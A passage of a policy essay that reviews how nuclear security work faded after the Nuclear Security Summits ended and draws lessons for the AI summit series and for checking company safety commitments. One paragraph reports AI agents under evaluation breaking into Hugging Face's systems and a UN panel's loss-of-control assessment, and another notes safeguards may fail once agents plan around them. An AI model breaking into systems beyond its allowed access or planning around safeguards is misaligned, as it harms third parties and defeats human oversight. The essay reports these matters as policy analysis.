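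Between 2018 and 2020, the average gain in the sabotage ranking fell to 0.9 points. The number of countries that raised their score for security measures dropped from 24 to nine. Among the 22 countries with weapons-usable material, only Belgium and Pakistan raised that score, compared with 19 between 2012 and 2018. Pakistan had adopted new rules on site protection and cybersecurity. NTI's *Progress on Global Nuclear Security Has Slowed Significantly* (2020) also reports that fewer countries were improving in all three rankings, and that those still improving were doing less.

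In 2023 NTI's scores for the countries with material fell for the first time, and their median dropped by 2.5 points. The risk environment had worsened in 12 of the 22 countries, compared with five in 2020, mainly because of political instability and crime or violence by armed groups. Eleven countries had also done less to reassure others about their security through steps such as hosting foreign reviewers. The pandemic probably explains part of that decline, since it interrupted the IAEA's review missions.

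The risk environment can worsen even when security measures stay the same, because those measures may face a more serious threat or a weaker government may have to maintain them. But some of the 2023 findings concerned the rules themselves. More than a third of the countries with nuclear facilities had no requirements for protecting them during a disaster, according to NTI's *Nuclear Security Conditions are Regressing in Dozens of Countries* (2023). NTI also found that civilian stocks of HEU were gradually declining and that more countries were meeting their main legal obligations.

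The 2026 edition, published in September, contains the worst results so far. Russia and the United States together hold 79 percent of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material, and NTI found that security conditions in both had deteriorated dramatically. The American score fell further than any country's ever had between two editions. The largest single cause was the reduced independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants. Russia's score fell mainly because it had suspended important international cooperation and was producing more weapons-usable material.

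The American result is more a warning about the future than evidence that sites are already less secure. A regulator that answers to politicians who want reactors built quickly may find it harder to insist on expensive security measures, but the effects could take years to appear. Still, the United States, which started the summits, now has less credibility in advising other countries on the independent regulators that the amended Convention calls for.

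Most other countries made slow progress or none. NTI counted 50 countries and areas with nuclear facilities or weapons-usable material in 2026. Only 26 of them required staff at nuclear sites to report suspicious behaviour by colleagues, and only 12 required an annual cybersecurity assessment. Thirty-three held joint exercises between a site's own guards and outside forces such as the police. No country had introduced a requirement for such exercises since 2023, and France, Slovakia and Belarus still had none.

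Weak reporting rules can have serious consequences. In 2014, the year of the Hague summit, an insider sabotaged the Doel power plant in Belgium, shutting down the reactor and causing about €30 million in damage. After seven years, investigators still did not have enough evidence to charge anyone.

NTI also identified 12 countries that were moving ahead, some long-standing leaders in nuclear security and others newer to the field. They had continued to improve their own security, supported other governments and worked more closely with international institutions. Their progress shows that governments can improve nuclear security without a leaders' summit, but 12 is few compared with the 53 countries that took part in the summits.

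### Countries that gave up their material

The summits' most solid achievement was clearing countries of weapons-usable material, and this is also where progress slowed most after they ended. Neakrase counts 15 countries that eliminated their civilian stocks during the summits and two that have done so since 2016. The rate fell from about one country every five months to about one every five years.

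NTI's 2020 edition says that no country had cleared its stocks since 2016, which seems to contradict Neakrase. The starting date may explain the difference. The number of countries with at least a kilogram of material fell from 24 in January 2016 to 22 in 2020, and a count starting that January would include Argentina, which gave up its HEU in the month of the last summit. Neakrase may instead mean Nigeria and Ghana. According to Roth and Bunn, the IAEA helped remove HEU from both countries after the summits, and small research stocks can fall below NTI's one-kilogram threshold. By either count, very few countries have cleared their territory in ten years.

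The rate at which countries gave up their material also began to fall before the summits ended. Seven countries gave up theirs in the two years before the 2014 edition. Only Uzbekistan did in the next two years, even though leaders met in The Hague and were preparing for the Washington summit.

One reason is that few suitable countries were left. Nine of the 32 countries with material in 2012 had nuclear weapons and were never going to give up all of it. That left 23 candidates, of which ten had cleared their stocks by 2020. The remaining 13 included Iran, Belarus, South Africa and Japan, which has a large civilian plutonium programme. A deadline and an offer to pay for shipping may persuade a government to give up a few kilograms of old reactor fuel, but they are less likely to change a national energy policy or settle a dispute with Washington. Some removals were still possible, as Norway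 agreed in 2021 to eliminate its HEU.

NTI found that stocks of weapons-usable nuclear material grew between 2020 and 2023 in France, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and Britain. In 2026, the main contributors to growth were countries that accumulate plutonium by reprocessing spent reactor fuel. The world's total stock of highly enriched uranium was still shrinking slowly, though several countries were adding to theirs. Another summit like the earlier ones might have done little about this, because seven of the eight countries listed above have nuclear weapons and the summit commitments hardly touched military programmes.

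### Testing the explanations against the dates

The slowdown after 2018 fits well with the loss of the deadline that the summits had set for leaders. NTI released the first three editions of its index shortly before the summits of 2012, 2014 and 2016, so there was one summit between each edition and the next until 2018. There was none between the 2018 and 2020 editions, when the gains almost stopped. The increase between 2016 and 2018 is consistent with this explanation because it includes whatever governments finished in time for the Washington summit and the laws they passed afterwards to keep their promises.

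If the leaders' meetings were driving improvement, the countries that attended should also have slowed more than those that never did. NTI's 2020 tables allow a rough test among countries without weapons-usable material:

| Countries without weapons-usable material | Average gain per two years, 2012–2018 (points) | Average gain, 2018–2020 (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 34 summit participants | 6.5 | 0.1 |
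| 119 other countries and Taiwan | 2.4 | 0.9 |

The participants had improved almost three times as fast as the others but then stopped improving, while the others continued to gain more slowly. This could be partly because many participants already had high scores and little room to improve. But nine of them still scored below 70 in 2020, and their gains also slowed, from 6.1 points to 0.9. Excluding Thailand, they did not gain at all. The scores for countries in this group cover treaties, laws and political risk, not guards or fences.

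A summit was not enough by itself, however, since security measures did not improve between 2014 and 2016, a period that included the Hague summit. This is the best evidence for the view that governments had already made the easy gains. That view explains the slowdown in removing material well, but the slowdown in strengthening rules less well. In 2020 the 22 countries with material averaged only 65 out of 100 for security measures, and NTI explicitly rejected the idea that progress had slowed because most of the work was finished. Writing a rule on staff vetting costs little compared with shipping uranium across an ocean, but it may be politically difficult if unions object to background checks or operators object to the cost.

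The effects of changed American priorities are hard to separate from those of losing the summ

deadline because the two changes came so close together. Donald Trump took office less than ten months after the last summit. The White House gave up its direct lead on the Contact Group in 2018, just before the period in which the scores stalled. The countries at the summits had also received most of the American pressure, so they would have slowed more than other countries whichever change was responsible.

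Renewed American interest after 2021 was not enough to restore progress, at least during a pandemic and a war. The Biden administration organised the request for further treaty reviews in 2022, but the security scores of countries with nuclear material fell in 2023.

The break with Russia in 2014 could explain some of the early slowdown, since it came at the right time and ended most joint work with the country that has the largest stocks of nuclear material. It does not explain why many countries that were not involved in the dispute stopped improving their rules. Russia's score for security measures was 17 points higher in 2020 than in 2012, though it had not changed since 2018. The worst damage seems to have come later, when Russia suspended more cooperation and produced more material.

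The pandemic and the full-scale invasion of Ukraine came too late to cause the slowdown of 2018 to 2020, since the 2020 edition appeared in July of that year, only four months into the pandemic and well before the invasion. Both are much more plausible causes of the decline in the 2023 edition. Neakrase argues that these crises, along with climate change, drew attention away from nuclear security. The pandemic is a less convincing reason for the lack of progress since 2023, but war is still a factor. *Nuclear disarmament, arms control, non-proliferation and security*, a review of 2025 by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, covers attacks on nuclear installations in Ukraine and Iran.

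The causes of the decline probably changed over time. Easy removals of nuclear material were running out by 2014. The loss of the summits and of strong American leadership then did the most damage between 2018 and 2020. The pandemic, the war and domestic decisions in Moscow and Washington account for much of the decline since. The changes at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, would be hard to blame on the end of the summits.

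### Evidence that would separate the causes

Ministry records could show when governments approved, postponed or dropped particular projects. If the deadline was the main cause, approvals should be concentrated in the months before each summit, and unfinished projects should have stalled after April 2016 even where money was available. The Index comes out only every two or three years, too seldom to show that timing.

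To isolate the effect of American policy, researchers could compare summit countries that relied on American money and technical help with those that paid for everything themselves. If both groups slowed equally after 2018, the loss of American assistance probably didn't cause the slowdown. A loss of American diplomatic pressure would be harder to rule out, because embassies had lobbied rich countries too.

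The Contact Group was responsible for assessing the summit commitments, but it never published a complete list of the unfinished ones. Such a list would help to test whether the easy work had run out. Many easy, uncontroversial pledges left undone would suggest that governments had lost interest, but if nearly all the remaining items involved plutonium programmes or military sites, the work had become harder.

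Even this evidence would mostly be about decisions and rules. Only tests at the sites, such as mock attacks and staged attempts by staff to remove material, can show whether security improved. Governments keep the results secret for good reasons, so outsiders may never be able to measure the summits' effect on the risk of theft.

### The judgements of people who followed the handover

Roth and Bunn concluded in early 2020 that the five action plans "have not led to much new action". Governments and institutions had already planned or begun much of what they did after 2016, and they carried out only a fraction of the new items in the plans. Roth and Bunn found no further international decisions, commitments or initiatives on nuclear security in the four years after the last summit. None of the five bodies assigned these plans had become a place where governments decided what to do next.

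Some later events qualify that conclusion. The parties to the amended Convention agreed on a substantial document in 2022, two groups of countries made new joint statements in 2024, and the United States and Romania launched the Global Forum. But none of these came from the action plans. The evidence since 2020 supports Roth and Bunn on the plans, because none of the five bodies has updated its plan or reported publicly on how much of it governments carried out.

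Holgate is more positive about what the summits achieved, arguing in The Foreign Service Journal in 2026 that many of the 935 national commitments and the institutional gains were irreversible and still reduce the threat. She is much less positive about what followed, and concedes in the same article that hopes for the leaders' diplomats "have not borne out".

Holgate's claim about irreversible gains is strongest for material that has left a country. Ukraine could not easily rebuild the HEU stock it gave up in 2012, and a research reactor converted to low-enriched fuel is unlikely to go back to HEU. Ratified treaties are also fairly durable. Rules, budgets and cooperation are easier to undo, as the recent declines in Russia and the United States show. Holgate recognises part of this problem, since she also writes that stocks of nuclear material are growing and that leaders have not given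 the subject enough attention or money.

Neakrase takes a position between these two. She accepts that momentum has faded and that the Contact Group and the IAEA's ministerial conferences have had mixed results after a promising start. But she sees "a solid foundation for future progress" in the 2022 treaty review, the three active information circulars, and continued training and advisory work. That foundation exists, but it mainly supports cooperation among specialists and has not yet produced national commitments on the scale of the summits. The Index would need to record such commitments before anyone could say that progress had resumed.

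All three judgements are compatible. The summits improved nuclear security, and many of the improvements lasted, but the arrangements meant to produce more of them mostly did not work. Specialists continued to meet and train, and a minority of governments kept improving their own nuclear security.

### Which arrangements lasted

| Body | Mandate | Membership | Money | Fixed calendar | Condition in 2026 |
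|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Four-year nuclear security plan approved by its board | More than 180 states | Small share of the regular budget; mostly voluntary contributions | Annual General Conference; ministerial conference every four years, next in 2028 | Active, with more training but unreliable funding and disputes over priorities |
| United Nations | Binding Resolution 1540 and a committee to oversee it | All 193 UN members | Voluntary trust fund and donors for assistance | Full review due by December 2027; mandate until November 2032 | Active, but with three expert posts vacant in March and no agreement on the experts' role |
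| INTERPOL | Police cooperation, including on nuclear smuggling | 190 countries in 2016 | Members' dues; a few donors for nuclear work | None in its action plan | Still operating, with American funding at risk |
| Global Initiative | Voluntary principles | 89 countries | No fees; hosts organised events | Plenary about every two years | Paused since 2022; the smaller Global Forum covers some of its work |
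| Global Partnership | Voluntary donors' group linked to the G7 | 31 members | Members' own budgets; projects worth $3.1 billion in 2025, including chemical and biological work | Two meetings a year under the G7 presidency | Active, though dependent on a few funders |
| Amended Convention | Legally binding treaty | 138 parties in April 2025 | No fund of its own; the IAEA hosts conferences | Review conference in April 2027; none guaranteed after that | In force and slowly gaining parties |
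| Contact Group | Informal joint statement | 40 founding governments and a few later members | None | Annual meeting planned alongside the IAEA's General Conference | Dormant since the pandemic |

A fixed calendar was not enough. The Contact Group and the Global Initiative both planned regular meetings, and both stopped.

The other bodies had someone with a duty to continue the work. At the IAEA that is the permanent staff, and in the Global Partnership it is whichever country holds the G7 presidency. The Security Council gave the 1540 Committee a mandate that runs for years, so the committee survived a dispute between two of its most powerful members.

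Their broader purposes also helped the IAEA, the UN, INTERPOL and the Global Partnership. Because they do other work, they can survive a loss of political support for nuclear security. The Global Initiative and the Contact Group existed only for nuclear terrorism and nuclear security. The amended Convention is just as narrow, but it is a treaty, and governments must formally decide to leave it.

Funding seems to have mattered less to whether the institutions survived than to what they achieved. The Global Partnership has no common fund, and the IAEA continued its nuclear security work after spending fell by a third. Meetings of officials cost very little, so the Contact Group could have continued if one government had been willing to convene it.

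These patterns are suggestive at best, because there are only seven cases and several advantages tend to occur together. A large treaty-based organisation, for example, usually has staff, a budget, a calendar and other work to do. The amended Convention comes closest to showing the effect of a duty to meet on its own, since its compulsory first review conference took place despite the pandemic and the war.

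## What the 2016 ending suggests for the AI summits

The AI summits, first held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, started much as the Nuclear Security Summits had. One government invited a few dozen others, the participants made voluntary promises, and nobody founded an organisation to follow up on them. Governments have not announced a last AI summit, so they still have time to work out what they would need to prepare before one.

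### The AI summits in late 2026

| Summit | Date | Main subjects or results |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | Safety of the most capable systems; a joint declaration and an international scientific report |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | Safety commitments by 16 companies |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | Safety alongside jobs, culture, public goods and global governance |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | A declaration of general principles, including transparency |
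| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | Planned theme: "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |

The guest list grew quickly. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), an Oxford memo by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, reports that Britain invited 27 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union to the first summit, and that the same group took part in the second. France then expected more than 90 countries in Paris. The memo is partly an insider's account, since its 30 authors include Henry de Zoete, who led the British government's work on the Bletchley Park summit.

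The agenda widened as well. The first two summits focused on "advanced AI", meaning systems at least as capable as the strongest of the day. In Paris, safety was part of one of five workstreams. According to EA Crux Project's wiki *International AI Safety Summits*, 58 countries signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain did not.

India was the first country from the Global South to host one of the AI summits. *Building Momentum*, an account of the meeting by the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes a declaration that stressed transparency, data on how people use AI, and models that work in more languages. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research lab DFRLab, is more critical and points out that the declaration contains principles but no way of holding anyone to them.

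Switzerland will host the fifth AI summit, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The summit's priorities are using AI for prosperity and making sure people use it safely. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. The government wants the summit to produce partnerships and initiatives that outlast it, but the announcement does not name a body to look after them. Swissinfo (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

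The summits have also become less frequent. Less than seven months separated the first two, and 16 months will separate New Delhi from Geneva.

### Proposals for the series' future

*The AI Summit Series*, by the British research organisation GovAI, noted that in January 2025 there were no public plans for a summit after Paris. GovAI hoped that governments would use the Paris meeting to settle what the series was for. Its *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* also called for a more transparent way of choosing hosts.

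Velasco and colleagues made the most detailed proposal that month. They wanted to keep advanced AI as the central subject and divide the summits into two tracks. A core group would negotiate on advanced AI, and a wider group chosen largely by the host would discuss how AI could serve the public. They suggested the European Union and 15 countries, including the United States and China, for the core group. Leading AI companies would also take part, possibly as observers.

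They also suggest ways to maintain continuity between summits. The previous, current and next hosts would plan the agenda together, a small team would stay in place from one summit to the next, and officials would meet between the annual summits to check progress on earlier promises. The memo also warns against too much structure. Hosts put great effort into the first summits partly because they could shape them, and fixed rules might weaken that interest.

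Little of this has happened. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in an update also called *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, welcome the wider participation and the announcement of hosts through 2028. But they find the series still depends on each host's agenda and a temporary secretariat, which limits its long-term effect on policy. They again argue for two tracks, a more durable secretariat and technical meetings between summits.

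*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares the present to a much earlier period, 1956 and 1957, when engineers were building the first full-scale nuclear power plants and governments were still working out the details of safety and security. At the Seoul AI summit, governments agreed to define thresholds for unacceptable risk. The paper proposes developing these agreements at later summits into common standards comparable to the IAEA's safeguards.

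The 2025 memo gives no end date for the AI summits. It draws on the G7, the G20 and the UN climate conferences but does not mention the Nuclear Security Summits. If anyone has proposed ending the AI summits on a set date, the idea has not affected the hosts' public plans.

The nuclear record gives some support to the memo's proposals, though the memo does not cite it. A permanent team could keep the list of promises that the Contact Group never had. Joint planning by successive hosts resembles the rotating G7 presidency, which kept the Global Partnership meeting after 2016. But both arrangements depend on there being another summit. After the last one, no new host would take over, and the core group would become an informal circle of officials much like the Contact Group. A secretariat within an existing organisation would be more likely to survive.

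### The bodies that could take on the work

The body closest to the original safety agenda is a network of government institutes that test AI models. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, set up to coordinate research, develop common testing practices and write guidance. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, as the UK government announced.

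*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the network's ten members: the European Union and institutes in Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It mentions no common budget, so the work presumably depends on what each government spends on its own institute.

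In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside testers. It covers how to choose a test that suits the question, how to make results from different testers comparable, and how to bring out a model's full abilities. The last of these matters because a tester who gives a model poor instructions may wrongly conclude that it lacks a dangerous ability. The members plan to cover AI agents next, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

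The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, reviews the scientific evidence. At the time of the Oxford memo, it had an advisory panel of 75 experts and the support of 30 countries, the United Nations and the European Union. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) record in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that specialists at a July discussion saw the report's risk categories in Chinese AI law and credited it with bringing different forums closer together. The report can inform a decision about a pledge, but nobody has asked its writers to check whether governments or companies keep their pledges.

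The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a UN scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve three-year terms. The panel writes one report a year, with shorter briefs on particular subjects as needed. Governments, companies and others discuss its findings at the Dialogue, which lasts up to two days. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue deals with military uses of AI.

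The resolution gives the two bodies little guaranteed funding. UN staff must support them "within existing resources", and governments, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose.

Both bodies started work in 2026. The first Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July in Geneva, was open to all 193 UN members. The second will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). Its chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have the harder job of getting governments to agree on priorities.

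The panel has already shown one advantage over the summits, which is that it can assess an incident without waiting for leaders to meet. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its assessment, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September, nine months before leaders were due to meet in Geneva. The assessment concluded that the agents had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them. It also warned that stopping this incident did not prove that people could control more capable agents.

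The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, hosts the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which is unrelated to the nuclear donors' group of similar name. France and Canada launched GPAI in 2018 to support responsible development of AI. Ministers and senior officials from its members met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside the AI summit, in a meeting chaired by Singapore and South Korea, according to GPAI (2026). GPAI therefore has the support of an established organisation and tends to meet when the summits do, although its work covers much more than advanced AI.

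The G7's Hiroshima AI Process gives companies a common format for reporting how they manage risks. Officials updated the format in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 leaders' texts from Évian that June did not mention the process, even though executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had joined the leaders for lunch. The nuclear donors also struggled to get their work onto the G7 leaders' agenda.

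### A mandate and steady money

AI has no counterpart to the IAEA, which could already send experts to review sites by the time the nuclear summits ended. The network has the expertise to test models but cannot require companies to provide them. The UN panel can describe the evidence but must avoid recommending policies to governments, which its chairs say would politicise its science.

There is good reason for that caution. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues that such panels lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. A panel that published a list of governments and companies that had broken their promises might soon have trouble getting reappointed, so somebody else should probably check whether promises are kept.

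None of the bodies clearly has stable funding for this work. The UN bodies depend partly on voluntary contributions, as the IAEA's nuclear security work does. Scientists and diplomats can write a report or hold a two-day meeting cheaply, but regularly testing new models and comparing companies' safety measures would take permanent staff and expensive computing.

Even the mandate of the UN bodies may not last. The resolution provides for an annual Dialogue but sets locations only for 2026 and 2027. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe understood that the Dialogue had authority for just one more session. The General Assembly may decide on the future of both bodies during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. If a summit handed its work to the Dialogue before that decision, the Dialogue might end soon afterward.

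### Which states take part

The UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. An agreement on the most capable AI systems would have a serious gap if it left out either country, much as the work on nuclear smuggling does without Russia.

Few of the possible successors include both the United States and China. China is not in the testing network, the G7 or the OECD. It has promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries, none of them Western, had agreed to set up by the summer of 2026. The United States has its own initiative on supply chains for computer chips and AI, Pax Silica, which has 24 signatories, including the United States.

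Both countries can attend the UN Dialogue, but the United States sent only working-level officials to the first session. On 25 November 2026, a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, for a draft resolution on AI governance. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on civilian AI, and that the United States and the European Union objected. The European objection suggests that the UN's role is more widely in dispute, whereas an American objection alone might be easier to explain by a change of administration.

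A move to the UN would also change the agenda. In the consultations before the Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank help for countries with less AI capacity first. Most other groups, such as researchers and companies, chose safety. Many governments have good reason to want this help, since they have few AI experts and little computing power. But summit supporters who expect the UN to concentrate on the most capable models could meet the same resistance the IAEA met from developing countries over nuclear security.

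The AI summits have been unusual in including China in a fairly small group. GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* reported in 2023 that some specialists thought the Bletchley Park summit might be the only chance to include China productively. That seems too pessimistic now that the UN Dialogue exists, but ending the summits would still remove one of the few places where Chinese officials have negotiated about advanced AI with a manageable number of other countries.

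### A break between the United States and China

The Global Initiative stopped in 2022 because the United States and Russia chaired it together. No AI body has that exact weakness, but a serious break between the United States and China would harm each of them in a different way.

The network would continue, because China was never a member. The greater risk is that the United States loses interest. In February, NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the country's testing institute, stated that the institute would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Every government does this to some extent, and it gives Washington a reason to stay. Britain coordinates the network, so the other members could keep meeting if the Americans left, but they would lose the institute with the closest ties to American AI companies.

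The UN panel's members serve as individuals, so a government cannot stop the work by recalling its delegates. The General Assembly decides the panel's future, and no country has a veto there. The panel could therefore survive a dispute that would paralyse the Security Council. Its work might still become less useful, because a majority that keeps the panel going against American wishes cannot make American companies share information with it.

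A summit is more fragile than a standing body but easier to repair. If either government stays away, as Russia did in 2016, the meeting loses much of its point. But a new host can invite everyone again the following year without negotiating a treaty or electing chairs. That is a reason to keep the summits until at least one standing body has both countries' cooperation.

### Dates for checking promises, and a way to recall leaders

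The AI calendar for the next two years is fuller than the nuclear calendar was in 2016. The UN Dialogue meets in May 2027, the Geneva summit follows in June, and the General Assembly's review takes place in the session that starts in September. None of these events is specifically tasked with checking whether governments and companies kept the promises they made at earlier AI summits.

Partnership on AI has offered to do some of this. It announced after the New Delhi summit that it would track commitments from all four AI summits and report where each one stood. The nuclear handover produced no such list. But the organisation works with AI companies, so outside reviewers should check its judgements about them, and it cannot make a government reply.

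The Seoul commitments show how a summit date can help, since the companies promised to publish their safety frameworks in time for Paris, less than nine months later. Velasco and colleagues credit the regular meetings with turning early discussion into such promises, and count the scientific report and several national institutes among the summits' other results. As in the nuclear case, part of this testimony comes from people who organised the meetings. Some of the companies might also have written their frameworks anyway.

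No rule prevents leaders from meeting again after a last summit. The nuclear leaders left that possibility open too, but a decade later they have not used it. A promise to reconvene would mean more if it named the government that had to send the invitations and the event that would oblige it to do so, such as a formal finding by the UN panel that an incident had exposed a danger no country could handle alone. Leaders could still refuse, but officials would not have to start by persuading a government to host.

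### Following the Seoul commitments to a new home

The companies' promises from Seoul are a good test of a handover because they are more specific than most summit texts. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Samsung among the 16 signatories. The companies pledged to have experts try to make their models misbehave, to protect their models' weights and to publish frameworks for dealing with severe risks. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model.

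Suppose that leaders ended the series in Geneva and asked the testing network to look after these promises. The network is the most natural choice, and the handover would probably unfold as follows:

1. **Acceptance.** The network's members would have to agree to take the task. This should be easier than it was at the IAEA, because all ten took part in the Bletchley Park summit. No excluded majority would resent the request.
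2. **Collection.** The staff could gather the published frameworks in a few days. They would soon see which companies had not published one or had stopped updating it.
3. **Comparison.** The network's guidance would help staff judge whether two companies had tested for the same ability in comparable ways. It would not tell them how much risk was too much. Until governments agree on thresholds, a company could set a lenient limit, stay within it and correctly state that it had followed its framework.
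4. **Inspection.** To check the security of model weights, somebody would need access to a company's systems. The American institute has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. These do not give the network's other members a right to see the results, and they need not cover the companies' own security.
5. **China.** At least one signatory is Chinese, but no Chinese institute belongs to the network. The company could cooperate voluntarily. Otherwise the review would cover mostly the companies of the network's own members.
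6. **Consequences.** If the staff found that a company had broken its promise, they could include this in a technical report, provided the members agreed to publish it. No leaders' meeting would be approaching at which the company or its government would have to explain.

The handover would work reasonably well for the first two steps and steadily less well after that. A reader could find out which companies had published a document but would learn much less about whether it made their models safer.

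Giving the whole task to the UN panel would not solve this. The panel could explain which kinds of safety framework seem to work, and it plans a brief on the effectiveness of governance instruments. But it has no inspectors and would be reluctant to rule on a particular company. The G7's Hiroshima process already has a reporting format, but companies use it voluntarily and China is not a G7 member.

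A handover divided among several institutions might work better. The network could write a common reporting form, each institute could check the companies in its own country, and China could appoint an institute to do the same. The UN panel would use the results in its annual report. This would be far from independent verification, because everyone would have to trust each institute to report honestly on companies its own government might want to protect. But it would produce comparable information and involve China without requiring it to join the network.

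Governments can also turn companies' promises into law, a kind of handover that was not available to the nuclear summits. Governments made nearly all the nuclear promises, and no higher authority could enforce them. Velasco and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on the summit commitments, and California's SB 53 already requires developers to report publicly on certain risks. National regulators may be better successors than any international body for promises like those from Seoul.

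Regulators cover only the companies in their jurisdiction, though, and their rules can differ. Specialists at the July discussion warned that different definitions of an AI incident could make reports from different places impossible to compare. New York and California have begun to coordinate theirs. A later government can also weaken a regulator, as the recent changes at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission show. Laws could replace the companies' promises, but governments would still need somewhere to compare those laws.

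### Whether to set an end date

The best argument for an end date is that leaders have little reason to prepare a successor while another summit is always coming. Each host can announce a new initiative and leave the follow-up to the next host. Announcing a last meeting would force governments to decide which body should take over the work and who should pay for it. It might also lead governments to keep some promises sooner, as the approach of the 2016 summit sped up the last ratifications of the amended Convention.

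Continuing a summit series for too long is also risky. After the first AI summit, Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues warned in *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit* that governments would have to decide how ambitious or merely formal their later participation would be. Longer gaps between summits and a broader agenda may be early signs of decline, although they could equally reflect the work of organising a much larger event. The nuclear summits ended before many leaders stopped coming, which is one reason people still remember them as a success.

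Setting an end date now would nevertheless be a mistake. In 2016, governments gave the work to bodies that were between ten and 93 years old, and still no institution took over the leaders' role of pressing for new decisions. The AI bodies are much younger. The UN panel held its first meeting in March 2026, and the network finished its first guidance four months later. Switzerland can ask both to help with the Geneva summit, but it cannot expect either to take the summit's place.

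The AI summits also have less settled work to hand over. Experts already knew how to guard nuclear material, but AI specialists do not yet agree on how to test agents. The UN panel says current safeguards might fail once agents can understand and plan around them. An organisation can routinely apply a known standard, but choosing the standard is a political decision, and leaders may have to make some of the hardest choices.

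A fixed list of tasks would be even less useful for AI because the technology changes so quickly. In its first report, the UN panel estimated that the capacity of AI agents on software tasks was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow to about five to sixteen times its starting level in the 16 months from New Delhi to Geneva. None of the five nuclear bodies updated its action plan in ten years. A plan for AI could be out of date before the first progress report, so the receiving body would need the authority to revise it.

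The speed of AI development can also be an argument against continuing the summits. If AI changes this much between summits, leaders who meet every 12 to 16 months are badly placed to supervise it, and the money might do more good in a permanent institution. This is a strong argument for building the institution soon, but governments do not have to stop the summits first. A Swiss summit that costs 6 million francs is unlikely to prevent them from paying for a permanent institution.

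AI companies could also wait out a deadline, as Findlay warned governments might do before the last nuclear summit. A company that promised in Geneva to improve its security within two years would have little to fear from breaking the promise if no summit followed.

Governments would be safer deciding on a last AI summit only after a successor institution had completed one full review of earlier promises. If the review failed because a company refused access or a government blocked publication, leaders could deal with the problem at their next meeting. The nuclear summits had no such trial because governments adopted the action plans on the last day of the final summit.

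The known dates of the AI summits leave time to plan an ending. Governments could use the Geneva summit in June 2027 to choose a body and give it a first set of promises to check. By the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates, they might have the results of those checks and should know more about the future of the UN panel and Dialogue. They could then choose a final year for the summits or decide that they still needed them.

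Under this plan, the conditions might never be met, and officials who enjoy summits could always judge the successor unready. Setting a date for the decision would reduce that risk without fixing the outcome in advance. The final summit would also need to schedule a later review meeting and require a named official to convene it, as the amended Convention did for its first conference. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who works on AI governance, promises to build on the four earlier summits and bring the many existing forums together. Switzerland could start by asking which of those forums is willing to check whether existing promises are being kept.
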